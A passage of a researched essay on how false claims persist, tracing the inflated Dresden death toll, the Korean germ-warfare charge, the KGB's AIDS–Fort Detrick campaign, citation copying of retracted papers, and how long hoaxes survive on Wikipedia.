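The same comparison appeared in a British air force journal. Thale's *Dresden* lists 71,379 dead at Hiroshima, over 80,000 at Nagasaki and 135,000 at Dresden. Irving's *Der Untergang Dresdens*, the German edition of his book, gives exactly the same figures for Hiroshima and Dresden close together in its opening pages. Estimates for Hiroshima vary a good deal, so the match suggests that Thale took the pair from Irving or from someone who had, but it isn't proof, because 71,379 also circulated separately. Kurt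 Vonnegut's novel *Slaughterhouse-Five* (1969) quotes the foreword that contains both numbers, which gave them a much larger readership than any work of history.

Teaching material has handled the figure differently. A course page at Stanford University gives a range of estimates from 35,000 to 135,000. The Zachor Foundation's undated page, *RAF and USAF Air Raids Devastate Dresden*, puts estimates near 100,000. Neither is a standard encyclopedia, so they are weak evidence about what encyclopedias printed. The Stanford range does show how a bad number can stay in circulation without anyone endorsing it. The lower end comes from a city administration that had burial records and the upper end from Voigt, but a student sees two estimates that seem equally reliable and may guess that the true figure is around 85,000.

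The latest prominent user of the 135,000 figure is the Russian Foreign Ministry, which DW found had posted it on X in 2023 without giving a source. The ministry did not invent the figure, and it is unclear whether anyone there knew it was wrong. A state can evidently get propaganda value from an error that someone else made.

### Dating the corrections

Good evidence against the high figures came out in stages. In 1965 the daughter-in-law of a Dresden police officer gave a historian the police report of 15 March 1945. In May 1966 a situation report from the police authorities in Berlin turned up with the same figures of 18,375 dead and 25,000 expected. The judge in Irving's case held that a dispassionate historian would have taken the two documents together as conclusive proof that Irving's TB 47 was a fake. May 1966 is therefore a fair exposure date for both the forgery and the figure of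 135,000. By that measure, Blix repeated the figure about 12 years after its exposure, and the Russian Foreign Ministry repeated it 57 years after.

Irving did publicise the new evidence. He wrote to The Times in the summer of 1966 and sent out 500 copies of his letter, for which the judge gave him credit. He then told his Italian publishers that the German figures did not deserve much weight. The 1967 British paperback lowered the toll to 100,000, but the German edition of the same year kept 135,000 as the most probable figure and gave TB 47 as much prominence as before. As late as 1995 he estimated the toll at 50,000 to 100,000. The letter to The Times also could not correct copies of the book already in libraries, and Blix cited the first edition.

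The authentic TB 47 came out in 1977. Götz Bergander, a journalist and historian of the raid, got it from a former police reservist who had held the original in 1945 and made copies. Nobody could reasonably cite the forgery after that, but Franz Kurowski did in 1995, in a book that put the dead at between 100,000 and 300,000. The judgment of 2000 made Irving's private letters public. In it, the judge concluded that the estimates of 100,000 or more that Irving was still giving in the 1990s "lacked any evidential basis", and put the true toll at 25,000 to 30,000.

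Some of the corrections contain mistakes of their own. *Allied Air Raid on Dresden* says the authentic TB 47 turned up in 1965, but the judgment makes clear that the document found that year was the police report on which the order was based. DW moves directly from the Russian ministry's figure of 135,000 to TB 47, as though Irving had got one from the other. Refuting the forgery does not disprove Voigt's estimate of 135,000, so a reader who learns that TB 47 is fake could reasonably go on believing that figure.

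The city's own figure was wrong as well. Officials gave 25,000 in early 1946, met with scepticism, and by the end of that year had settled on 35,000, counting 32,000 buried and 3,000 presumed still under the ruins. A higher number would have served East German propaganda, which portrayed the raid as a crime of Western imperialism, but the authorities kept to 35,000 until 1990. After reunification, critics accused them of having falsified the figure for political reasons, although it was in fact too high.

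The historians' commission began work in November 2004 and tried to settle the death toll by counting the dead individually. Neutzner and colleagues note that nobody had attempted this since 1946, despite all the argument over the number. One group collected every surviving record of an individual burial, while another used death certificates and court declarations of death. The Local's *Historians lower death toll in Dresden bombing* reported the commission's 2008 interim result, which put the likely toll at 18,000 and the maximum at 25,000. The final report in March 2010 kept that maximum.

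The commission's database leaves little room for a higher death toll. It lists about 20,100 named people who certainly or probably died in the February raids, and about 6,300 who were buried without a name. The sum, 26,400, counts some people twice, because families of the missing later obtained declarations of death for relatives who already lay in unnamed graves. Even if nobody were counted twice, the total would be only about 6% above 25,000.

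The commission also tested the usual reasons for doubting the records, including the common assumption that refugees filled the city and died uncounted. Neutzner told DW that refugee trains had to leave within 24 hours and that only several thousand refugees were probably there that night, though Overy's older chapter suggests at least 100,000 extra inhabitants. The burial and registration records matter more here than either estimate, since they include refugees who died. The commission's finding has not persuaded a regional branch of the far-right AfD party, which has complained on X that the numbers are "still kept small today".

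### Germ warfare in Korea

The documents that refute the high figures for Dresden are in archives open to the public. The charge that the United States waged germ warfare in the Korean War is a harder case, because historians have disputed the refutation too. In February 1952, the North Korean and Chinese governments accused American forces of air-dropping insects infected with plague, cholera and other diseases. The Soviet Union spread the charge worldwide. That September, an international scientific commission, whose best-known member was the Cambridge biochemist Joseph Needham, endorsed it in a report of more than 600 pages. The commission relied mainly on witnesses and specimens that its hosts supplied. Like the Burdenko report on Katyn, its report gave later writers a seemingly authoritative source to cite.

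In January 1998 the Japanese newspaper Sankei Shimbun reported on twelve Soviet documents from 1952 and 1953. The American researchers Kathryn Weathersby and Milton Leitenberg then published translations and commentaries in the *Cold War International History Project Bulletin*. In one document, from May 1953, Moscow instructs the Soviet ambassador in Beijing to tell Mao Zedong that it had been misled and that "the accusations against the Americans were fictitious". In others, Soviet advisers describe helping the North Koreans prepare false sites of infection for foreign visitors.

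The dispute was about the texts' provenance. Someone had copied them by hand in a closed Russian archive, so nobody outside could examine the originals for signatures or stamps. Weathersby acknowledged the problem but thought the documents too detailed, and too consistent with other Soviet records, to be forgeries. Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman, historians at York University in Toronto, disagreed. Their book *The United States and Biological Warfare* (1998) drew on Chinese sources and on records of the American weapons programme to argue that the attacks had happened. They objected that the twelve texts were unverifiable copies and, even if genuine, came out of the power struggle after Stalin's death, when Beria was using the affair against a rival.

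The second objection deserves more weight than the first. Officials who testified while Beria was looking for someone to blame are poor witnesses, even if the documents are authentic. The deciding evidence is a memoir that Beria could not have influenced. Leitenberg's *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons by the United States during the Korean War* (2016) includes this memoir, by Wu Zhili, who ran the Chinese army's health service in Korea. Wu wrote in 1997 that the germ war had been a false alarm, and a Chinese journal published the text in 2013. By his account, the scare began with soldiers' reports of insects on the snow, and the leadership had already made the accusation public when its own investigators failed to find evidence. The charge therefore looks false, though it may have started as an honest mistake that three governments went on to exploit.

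The Korean claim was exposed in 1998, 46 years after the charge, if one accepts the Soviet copies as proof, or in 2013 if one requires a named witness in print. An author who cited Endicott and Hagerman in 2005 could fairly say that the question was still open, but nobody could say that of TB 47 after 1977.

### Why citations preserve errors

A citation is supposed to let readers check a claim, but most readers assume someone else already has. In *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury estimated how many authors skip the check by looking for misprints, such as wrong page numbers, in references to a well-known physics paper with about 4,300 citations. They found 196 misprints, but only 45 distinct ones, and the most common appeared 78 times. Two people rarely make the same mistake by chance, so authors who repeated a misprint probably copied the reference from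 someone else.

The simplest version of the estimate divides the number of distinct misprints by the total:

45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

This is the share of misprinted references in which the citing author seems to have made the error while working from the original. If careful and careless typists copy equally often, the same share of correct references should also come from the original. Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that only about 20% of citing authors had read the paper. That is probably too low, because the method measures copied references, and a physicist might read a paper properly but still paste the reference from a colleague's list to save time. One famous paper also can't represent all of scholarship. The method uses the same principle as the paired figures for Dresden and Hiroshima, where an oddly specific detail reveals how a claim was passed on.

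Retracted papers allow a more direct test, because the journal announces the correction and it has a date. In *Continued Use of Retracted Papers* (2021), Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider started with 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and extracted the sentences that cited them in later articles. Of the 13,252 such passages published after the retraction, 5.4% acknowledged it. Some of the others may have been written before the retraction, since an article can take a year or more to reach print.

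That excuse is weaker when citations continue for a decade. Schneider and three colleagues studied citations of a clinical trial of a nutritional supplement, which the journal *Chest* published in 2005 and retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. They read 112 later articles that cited the trial, up to 2019, and 107 of them did not mention the retraction. Forty-four of those described the trial in some detail, so readers could absorb the false result without opening the original. Shi and colleagues found that Wikipedia's editors also continue to cite retracted papers.

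History books have no equivalent of a retraction notice. A publisher can revise the next edition or let a title go out of print, but no database attaches a warning to the old edition. The judgment against Irving is the closest equivalent, but a reader has to know about the case to find it. Anyone who follows Blix's footnote still finds the 1963 edition, which puts the death toll at 135,000.

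## How a planted story survives in popular belief: AIDS and Fort Detrick

Historians can use footnotes to trace a false death toll from one book to the next, but people who believe a rumour about a disease seldom know where they first heard it, so surveys are needed to measure how long the belief lasts. One example is the KGB's claim that HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, came out of weapons research at Fort Detrick, a US Army base in Maryland. Russia's foreign intelligence service admitted the KGB's role in 1992. In 2021, 15% of American adults still agreed that AIDS was a way of destroying minorities. That belief differs slightly from the claim the KGB planted, which limits what the polls can prove.

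### The campaign in documents

The story first appeared in India in mid-July 1983 (sources give both the 16th and the 17th), when the Soviet-funded newspaper *Patriot* ran a front-page letter from an unnamed "well-known American scientist and anthropologist". The letter said that the Pentagon had created AIDS in experiments at Fort Detrick and was running similar experiments in Pakistan, from where the disease could reach India. This built on a 1982 claim in *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, a KGB-controlled Soviet paper, that a University of Maryland research centre in Lahore was breeding mosquitoes to spread disease. The uproar over that claim forced the centre's director to leave Pakistan. East Carolina University's *Operation Denver*, an outline of the campaign, quotes the historian Thomas Rid's estimate that the *Patriot* letter was about 80% fact. The letter had little effect, and two years passed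 before the next attempt to spread the story.

Historians have found no document proving that the KGB wrote the *Patriot* letter. The earliest firm evidence of the campaign is a telegram of 7 September 1985 from the KGB to Bulgarian state security, which Christopher Nehring found in an archive in Sofia. Selvage and Nehring published a translation in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* (2019). The KGB wanted people abroad to believe that AIDS came from secret American experiments with a biological weapon "that spun out of control". As support, it pointed to facts already reported in the Indian press. If the KGB had planted the letter, as Selvage and Nehring suspect, it was citing its own story. *Literaturnaya Gazeta* publicly revived the story on 30 October 1985 and cited *Patriot* as support. German newspapers had used Swedish reports about Dresden in much the same way in 1945.

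In 1986 Jakob Segal, a retired Soviet biologist living in East Germany, and his wife Lilli, also a scientist, made a scientific case for the story, arguing that the US military had built HIV from two other viruses, one of which infected sheep. Their study circulated in a brochure, *AIDS: USA home-made evil, NOT out of AFRICA*, at a summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Harare, Zimbabwe, in August and September. Many Western scientists were then arguing, correctly, that HIV had originated in Africa. Many Africans heard this as an accusation, and the brochure offered them another explanation. A British tabloid, the *Sunday Express*, ran Segal's claims in October, and more than 40 articles on them appeared around the world in the first three months of 1987. On 30 March that year the CBS Evening News reported the Soviet accusation without any response from the US government.

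The Soviet Union backed away from the story that autumn. The US government's Active Measures Working Group had been publicising the campaign, and on 23 October the secretary of state, George Shultz, confronted Gorbachev about it. A week later the Soviet newspaper *Izvestiya* published an article in which two Soviet scientists denied that AIDS was man-made. AIDS was also spreading in the Soviet Union by then, and doctors there needed accurate information. According to the Georgian fact-checking site Myth Detector, Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, confirmed in 1992 that the KGB had invented the story.

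The admission makes 1992 a reasonable exposure date, though a late one, because from then on even the successor to the service that had spread the story disowned it. Scientists had rejected the story years earlier, and the spy chief's admission added no scientific evidence about the virus.

### How much the Stasi did

The East German security service, the Stasi, told the Bulgarians that it had played a large part. In a plan dated 3 September 1986, its disinformation department promised them a scientific study that would prove AIDS came from American weapons research, evidently the Segals' study. Wolfgang Mutz, the department's deputy head, hinted that the Stasi had helped to photocopy and distribute the Harare brochure, and claimed that it had drawn Segal to the subject. Segal always maintained that nobody had prompted the research, which began in the summer of 1985.

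Geissler and Sprinkle (2013), in *Disinformation squared*, concluded that the story was not a Stasi success and that later writers had believed Stasi officers' boasts. They traced the earliest identifiable contributors to the story to the West and found that the KGB's measures ran at least from July 1983 to October 1987. Selvage and Nehring give the Stasi a bigger role. They found that an officer had opened a file on the protection of East German AIDS researchers on 6 September 1985, the day before the KGB's telegram, and had apparently registered the Segals in it. The Stasi also gave Segal at least one piece of advice about the study, but Selvage and Nehring leave open how far it influenced the research.

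About 90% of the Stasi foreign branch's files disappeared in 1989 and 1990, so the argument rests largely on what officers told their allies. Mutz had an obvious motive to exaggerate. A 1987 KGB telegram is better evidence, because the KGB gained little by sharing the credit. In it, the KGB wrote that the East Germans had cooperated in the campaign since 1985 and that Segal's writings had found an audience in Africa, but it did not claim that either service had written them.

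The Stasi probably helped distribute the Segals' work, but nothing shows that it supplied the idea. Segal seems to have believed the thesis and defended it until his death in 1995. If he did believe it, the campaign's most influential text was mistaken but sincere, and two intelligence services found it useful.

### What the American polls show

Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022), in *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, repeated old poll questions word for word. One asked Americans how far they agreed that "AIDS is a form of systematic destruction of minorities like blacks and Hispanics". In November 1995, 16% agreed completely or mostly. In May 2021, 15% did. The half-life formula gives

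t½ = 25.5 × 0.693 / ln(16/15) ≈ 270 years

The polls show no measurable decline, so this number is not a forecast. If opinion had not moved, two polls of this size would still differ by a point or more about 42% of the time (p = 0.416). That p-value implies that the true change could be anything from a fall of about 3.4 points to a rise of about 1.4. Even a 3.4-point fall would mean a half-life of roughly 75 years.

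Belief in another American story did collapse. In July 1991, 43% of people thought that Ronald Reagan's 1980 campaign had made a deal with Iran to hold American hostages until after the election. By May 2021 only 12% did:

t½ = 29.8 × 0.693 / ln(43/12) ≈ 16 years

Nobody has shown that a state planted the hostage story, so it serves only as a comparison. It is also an extreme case, since no other belief in the study fell as far. Uscinski and colleagues found ten suitable questions that pollsters had first asked before 2010, all of them dating from before 2000. Belief fell on seven of the ten questions.

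| Claim | First poll | May 2021 | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police framed O.J. Simpson | 34% (1995) | 11% | 16 years |
| Reagan's campaign made a hostage deal | 43% (1991) | 12% | 16 years |
| There is a national conspiracy to kill police | 44% (1970) | 16% | 35 years |
| Roosevelt knew of the plan to bomb Pearl Harbor | 31% (1991) | 19% | 42 years |
| A conspiracy killed Martin Luther King | 59% (1981) | 33% | 48 years |
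| A conspiracy killed Robert Kennedy | 48% (1981) | 43% | 250 years |
| AIDS is a systematic destruction of minorities | 16% (1995) | 15% | 270 years |

The other three concerned John F. Kennedy's assassination, the moon landings and UFOs. Belief in the first two rose, and belief in the third barely changed. The AIDS belief is therefore durable but not unique, and a state campaign isn't needed to explain such durability. The two beliefs that declined fastest concerned a single trial and a single election, which people stopped arguing about. AIDS remained a danger, and some Americans still had reasons to distrust the government. Uscinski and colleagues also suspect that a topic's prominence matters, though they warn that many other factors do too.

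Each half-life here comes from only two polls, so it cannot show when the decline took place. The hostage story could have lost most of its believers by 1995. Polling methods have also changed. The 1995 poll probably used live interviewers, as most did then, while the 2021 poll used online volunteers. People may be less willing to admit an unusual belief to an interviewer. If so, more than 16% held this one in 1995, and there has been a real decline that the two figures don't show.

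### How wording changes the answer

Other surveys sampled different groups and asked different questions. RAND's *Conspiracy Beliefs Among African Americans Deter Condom Use* (2005) describes a national telephone survey of 500 African Americans aged 15 to 44. The Advocate (2005) reported its results in more detail. *Belief in AIDS origin conspiracy theory and willingness to participate* (Russell and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with 1,133 people in four cities in 1999 and 2000, and with 1,162 people in three other cities in 2003. *Conspiracy beliefs and knowledge about HIV origins among adolescents in Soweto* (Hogg, Nkala and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 830 South Africans aged 14 to 19, conducted between 2010 and 2012.

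| Who answered | What they accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, May 2021 | AIDS is a systematic destruction of minorities | 15% |
| US adults, June 2020 | A secret organisation created the virus and spread it on purpose | 19% |
| African Americans aged 15–44 | AIDS "was produced in a government laboratory" | nearly 27% |
| African Americans aged 15–44 | AIDS is a form of genocide against African Americans | about 15% |
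| Black adults in three cities, 2003 | A government plan for genocide is a "very or somewhat likely" cause | 34.1% |
| Soweto adolescents | HIV came from the US government | 2.3% |

The statement about a government laboratory is the closest to what the KGB planted, and far more of the same 500 people agreed with it than with the statement about genocide. Someone who believes that the virus escaped by accident can accept the laboratory statement and reject the genocide one. The KGB's 1985 telegram described an experiment that got out of control and did not allege a plan to kill minorities. The 1995 question, which has the longest record, therefore misses some people who accept the KGB's version and includes others who got a different theory from another source.

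Two surveys of black Americans, taken a few years apart, put belief in genocide at about 15% and 34.1%. The higher figure includes people who thought it merely "somewhat likely" and comes from only three cities. Such differences in method can easily hide a real trend. Kisa and Kisa (2025), in *Health conspiracy theories*, a review of 25 studies, nonetheless interpret the results of Russell and colleagues as an increase between the two rounds, from 27.8% to 34.1% among black respondents and from 23.6% to 21.9% among Hispanic ones. The Hispanic figures show a decrease. The figures for black respondents come from different cities, and the gap may not reflect a real difference even between those cities. According to NEJM Clinician, 31% of the combined sample was black, which suggests about 350 black respondents in each round, and chance could produce a six-point gap between groups that small.

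In Soweto, 45% of the adolescents did not know where HIV came from and 20% correctly said apes or monkeys. Only 8.6% gave any conspiratorial origin, though the study's abstract mistakenly says "one third". Each adolescent gave one origin rather than agreeing or disagreeing with a list of statements, which probably lowered the figure. It is still strikingly low given the views of Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008. The historian Douglas Selvage writes in The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver”* that Mbeki had come to believe several such theories, including the Fort Detrick one. As in the 2010 Russian poll on Katyn, far more people did not know the answer than believed the false one.

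The effects of these beliefs on health are less clear than accounts of the campaign often suggest. RAND found that black men who held them were less likely to use condoms. Russell and colleagues found no link between the beliefs and unwillingness to take part in medical research, and Kisa and Kisa summarise a study of 226 older adults in which believers were more likely to have had an HIV test. Selvage and Nehring hold the KGB and the Stasi at least partly responsible for deaths in the epidemic. Their share of the responsibility depends on how many believers would have thought otherwise without the campaign.

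### Fort Detrick as a tracer

Suspicion of the US government did not start with the KGB. In 1983 some gay Americans were already accusing it of making the virus to kill them, partly out of anger at the Reagan administration's slow response. Similar theories spread among African Americans as it became clear that the disease was hitting them especially hard. These theories had a real precedent in the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in black sharecroppers from 1932 to 1972 without treating them effectively, even after penicillin became available. aidsmap's *African American people’s AIDS conspiracy beliefs* reports one researcher's argument that such rumours come from distrust and social anxiety, and that factual education alone will not correct them. Moscow's confession would not be expected to correct them either, since it gave nobody a new reason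 to trust the US government.

The KGB took theories that were already circulating, added Fort Detrick as the location and spread the result abroad. American conspiracy theorists then began citing texts connected to the KGB, while the KGB cited the Americans. The 1995 poll came eight years after the campaign wound down, so it cannot show how much the KGB increased belief in the story.

Selvage and Nehring suggest using the words "Fort Detrick" to trace the KGB's influence. Other people had blamed the government for AIDS, but the KGB made this base famous, so a modern AIDS theory that names it probably owes something to the KGB, at least indirectly. Simkin and Roychowdhury similarly used misprints to detect copied citations.

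A mention of Fort Detrick, however, is weaker evidence that a text drew on the KGB's story than a repeated misprint would be. The base had been the centre of American germ warfare research, so someone who suspected a weapons laboratory could have thought of it independently. The organisation of Lyndon LaRouche, a perennial right-wing presidential candidate, also promoted a rival version, claiming that Soviet infiltrators had engineered the virus in National Cancer Institute facilities at Fort Detrick. Selvage thinks that LaRouche's organisation and the KGB borrowed from each other even as they traded attacks. A later text that mentions the base could draw on either version.

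The tracer also misses people who absorbed the KGB's story but forgot the name of the base, which none of the survey questions above mentions. In web text it catches too much, because articles debunking the campaign also name Fort Detrick. The tracer is most useful for working out where a text got its story, once someone has read the text and established that it endorses the claim.

### The wrong codename

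The Stasi registered its part of the campaign as "Denver" on 17 July 1986. Many accounts call the campaign "Operation Infektion", a name that comes from Günter Bohnsack, a former officer in the Stasi's disinformation department whose own office was not directly involved. Selvage and Nehring did not find the word "Infektion" in the East German or Bulgarian files on AIDS.

On 7 October 2019, a Google search for "INFEKTION" together with "AIDS" and "KGB" returned 86,700 results. Such totals are rough, and some of the pages may have included corrections of the name. But publications that readers would trust also used the mistaken name. A 2009 article in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, had "Operation INFEKTION" in its title, and The New York Times used the name for a video series about Russian disinformation.

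The wrong codename is easier to trace to its source than the Fort Detrick claim. It appears in none of the known files, so a writer who uses it almost certainly took it from Bohnsack or from someone who relied on him. An article in Out (2017) that warned readers about the AIDS story repeated the wrong codename. It also attributed the telegram of September 1985 to the East German secret police, citing The New York Times, and called Primakov the Russian prime minister in 1992, a post he did not hold until 1998. None of these errors affects the article's main point, that the story was planted, so a reader who agreed with it had little reason to check them.

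Selvage corrected the name in the abstract of *Operation “Denver”* (2019), a longer study in the *Journal of Cold War Studies*. In the 2020 interview with The MIT Press Reader, Selvage complained that practically the whole internet still had it wrong. East Carolina University now uses "Denver", though its reading list still includes the 2009 article with its original title. The false name will stay in the literature for as long as people cite that article, even if every new author gets it right.

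### New diseases, old accusation

In February 2018 the French edition of Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, cited Segal's Fort Detrick thesis in an article about the dangers of American military bases. The Russian intelligence service had disowned the story in 1992. Russian outlets more often apply the accusation to other diseases than repeat the AIDS claim. Selvage and Nehring think this is because that admission makes the AIDS claim hard to present as new.

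During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Russian state outlets claimed that the United States, Britain and the former apartheid government of South Africa had engineered the virus to kill black Africans. Selvage pointed out the resemblance to the AIDS campaign in an interview with Voice of America, an American state broadcaster. RT, another Russian state outlet, reposted video of the interview, and many comments repeated the Ebola claim. Selvage and Nehring could not tell whether the commenters were ordinary readers or had been paid to comment. In 2020 Russian propagandists spread similar rumours about Covid-19, and Selvage was surprised to see the Chinese government adapt the old Soviet story too.

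The accusation against the Richard Lugar Center in Georgia follows the *Patriot* letter more closely. The US Defense Department's Threat Reduction Agency funded the centre, which first worked on securing material left over from the Soviet germ warfare programme and later on public health, including hepatitis C. In 2018 Russian media claimed that the centre was testing biological weapons and had infected Georgians, and that the pathogens could spread to Russia. The 1983 letter had claimed that American experiments in Pakistan posed the same danger to India.

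In March 2022, soon after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia told the UN Security Council that American-backed Ukrainian laboratories were developing biological weapons. The UN's disarmament chief answered that the organisation knew of no such programme. Here too the Pentagon had paid for work at real laboratories, so fact-checkers could not truthfully deny all American involvement and had to explain what the money was for.

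Each of these stories needs its own planting and exposure dates. Treating them as one narrative would make the AIDS story look uncorrected, even though Primakov, a Russian intelligence chief, withdrew it. It could also make his admission about AIDS seem to cover the other stories, but Russian officials have made no comparable admission about Ebola, the Lugar Center or the laboratories in Ukraine.

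## How long false entries survive in Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, with the time of each change and the account or internet address it came from. Researchers can therefore measure how long a false statement stayed up far more precisely than they can for a printed encyclopedia or a rumour. How long a falsehood lasts depends on the form it takes. Editors flag most invented articles within an hour of reviewing them. A plausible false sentence in a genuine article has about a 50% chance of lasting two days, and a false account of a Nazi camp in Warsaw lasted 15 years.

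### What happens to an edit

Software checks an edit first. Filters block changes that match known patterns of abuse, such as strings of obscenities, and automated programs undo others that look like vandalism. This works well against crude damage, but a filter cannot detect that a well-written sentence is untrue. An opinion piece in The Signpost (2013), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, noted that vandalism now seldom lasted more than a few seconds, but that fabrication persisted and might even be spreading.

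Since November 2007, experienced editors called patrollers have also reviewed new articles on English Wikipedia. Kumar and colleagues found that patrollers reached 80% of them within an hour and 95% within a day. A patroller who suspects a hoax puts a warning on the page, and other editors then discuss whether to delete it. Of the hoaxes that editors eventually deleted, 88% were gone within a day of the warning. But in one part of the study, patrollers had flagged 12,901 hoaxes and missed 2,692, or about one in six. Patrollers can also build up a backlog. In 2015 the South African news site IOL reported 5,476 unreviewed pages, the oldest of which had waited about 111 days.

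A change to an existing article doesn't go through this review. It appears in a feed of recent edits and on the watchlists of editors who follow that page. Those editors often know the subject and can catch mistakes that no filter would, but an obscure article may have nobody watching it. If no editor catches the error, correction depends on a reader noticing and fixing it.

*Online Disinformation and the Role of Wikipedia* (2019), a literature review, describes volunteers, especially patrollers, as the site's main defence and recommends helping them assess outside sources. A patroller can see at once whether a claim has a footnote, but checking whether the cited book is reliable takes far longer, particularly if it is in another language.

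### Invented articles

Kumar and colleagues studied hoaxes that were whole articles about invented people, places or events. Editors flagged 90% of them within an hour of patrol and another 2% by the end of the first day. About 1% (200 articles) lasted more than a year.

These percentages understate the problem for anyone who copies the whole site on a single day, as developers do when they collect training data. Suppose editors eventually catch 1,000 hoaxes a year and the survival times match the study's. The 920 flagged within a day, nearly all of them within an hour, would be online for a combined total of less than 60 days, counting from patrol to flagging. The ten that last more than a year would be online for a combined total of over ten years. A copy made on an average day would therefore contain at least ten of the long-lived hoaxes and probably none of the 920.

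To find out what helped a hoax survive, the researchers picked 301 that had lasted at least a month and drawn at least five views a day. They compared these with hoaxes that patrollers had caught and with legitimate articles created on the same days.

| | Legitimate articles | Hoaxes that survived | Hoaxes caught at patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 134 | 105 |
| Average share of plain text, without links or other formatting | 58% | 71% | 92% |
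| Median number of links to other articles | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Title already mentioned in another article | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Author's account less than an hour old | 3% | 25% | 60% |

The hoaxes that survived were long and looked like proper Wikipedia articles. The genuine articles that editors wrongly flagged as hoaxes were 81% plain text, which made them look less like Wikipedia articles than the successful hoaxes did. Appearance therefore seems to have influenced editors a good deal.

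Some hoaxers also appear to have planted mentions of their subjects in other articles before creating the hoaxes. For 24% of the surviving hoaxes, the first mention in another article appeared less than an hour before the hoax, compared with under 5% for legitimate articles. Users without accounts added 45% of the first mentions of hoaxes, compared with 19% for legitimate articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers but could not confirm it.

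Among hoaxes that lasted at least a week, the median article got three views a day, but 24 passed 10,000 views in total. The more popular ones tended to be caught slightly sooner. Elebiary and Ciampaglia found that hoaxes are more likely than legitimate articles created on the same day to follow a surge of public interest in their topic. Hoaxers may therefore be choosing subjects that people are already looking up.

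People are poor at spotting hoaxes from the page alone. When Kumar and colleagues showed volunteers a hoax beside a real article and did not let them search the web, the volunteers picked the hoax 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A computer model identified the hoax in 86% of the same pairs, but it could also use information not visible in the article's text, namely the author's editing history and earlier mentions of the title elsewhere on the site. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), which presents a newer collection of hoax articles, identifies detection from the text alone as a gap in the research.

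### False sentences in genuine articles

Planted narratives are usually about real subjects, such as Katyn, Dresden and AIDS, so a false account would enter Wikipedia as a few sentences in an existing page. Such sentences aren't labeled, so nobody can compile a list of them as Kumar and colleagues did for hoax articles. Several people have instead added false statements themselves and timed how long editors took to respond.

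In an early test of Wikipedia, professor Alexander Halavais added subtle errors, including a claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. Volunteers removed all the errors within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006).

P.D. Magnus got a different result in November and December 2007. Magnus's *Fibs in the Wikipedia* includes the full raw data, which cover 36 false statements about philosophers. Editors removed 15 and marked three more as needing a citation. The other 18 were untouched after 48 hours.

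Anderson (2008), in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, gives a median response time of 2 hours 15 minutes, which covers only the false statements that somebody caught. Including the 18 that nobody caught raises the median to at least about two days.

The 15 removals also overstate how many errors editors found independently. One editor removed three of the statements within minutes, and another did the same with a different three. An editor who finds one false edit often checks whatever else that user has changed. Magnus had tried to make the edits hard to connect, but Anderson reports that editors on patrol for vandals still caught 20–25% of them. Such checks may help explain Halavais's result. They also suggest that someone who makes only one false edit from each account is more likely to succeed.

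Chance also affected how long false entries survived. Magnus had written that David Hume wrestled with local sportsmen in Bristol. Nobody changed the sentence for 52 hours. Then a vandal added obscenities to the article, and the editor who removed them noticed the wrestling claim and asked for a source.

Dull false claims may last longer than lurid ones. Editors took two minutes to remove a statement that a wild dog had mauled the young Kierkegaard, but left one about Karl Popper living on a cooperative farm. There are exceptions, including an invented duel that supposedly killed the philosopher Salomon Maimon, and a sample of 36 statements is too small to settle the question.

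Later tests were no more encouraging. Durusau (2015), in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist [Read Responsibly]*, reports that Gregory Kohs put misinformation into 30 articles over several months, and that in 63% of cases it lasted for weeks or months. Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, repeated the original experiment and found "surprisingly similar results", although both the site and its community had changed. These are small studies by people working alone, but they suggest that how quickly editors delete hoax articles is a poor guide to how they handle a single false sentence.

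Correction can be slow even after an outside authority has withdrawn a claim. Shi and colleagues found a median of 3.68 years for citations of retracted papers, but the time varies widely by field. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) gives a median of 228 days for the physical sciences, the fastest field, and longer times for the life and health sciences. Wikipedia may handle false claims better on heavily watched topics. Avieson, in *Editors, sources and the go back button*, credits it with blocking false claims about Covid-19 while the large social networks struggled to contain them.

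### The longest-lived hoaxes

The record for the longest hoax on Wikipedia's public list has changed hands several times. These four articles lasted especially long:

| Article | Supposed subject | Time online | Came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar'Edo Wens | Aboriginal Australian god | 9 years 9 months | March 2015 |
| The Gates of Saturn | Television show | 14 years 5 months | August 2020 |
| Mustelodon | Extinct mammal | 14 years 9 months | August 2020 |
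| Jacob Isaacson | American composer | nearly 17 years 8 months | February 2026 |

Isaacson's Wikipedia biography dated from June 2008. An editor nominated it for deletion because it had no reliable sources, then noticed that its author had edited only one other article, about the British band Pram. The editor emailed the band, and its member Matt Eaton admitted within the hour that he had invented Isaacson for a film festival performance. The page had drawn less than one human view a day, and no other article linked to it.

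Some editors look for hoax articles. Business Insider's *Wikipedia's longest hoax ever gets busted after more than 10 years* describes how one editor, Calamondin12, picks at random from the tens of thousands of articles that no other article links to. That method would miss hoaxes that other articles link to and false sentences in well-read articles.

Some falsehoods are discovered only when the person responsible confesses. The journalist EJ Dickson and a friend made up a claim as a prank. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2014) reports that five years later Dickson saw people repeating it on Twitter, including an editor for the New Yorker. Wikipedia's editors removed the claim after Dickson admitted the prank in print.

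Older hoaxes may still be undiscovered, so the longest-lived hoax on the list gives only a lower bound on how long one can survive. When hoaxes are discovered also depends on how hard people look. The Signpost (2020) reports that two hoaxes, each more than 14 years old, were discovered in the same month of 2020.

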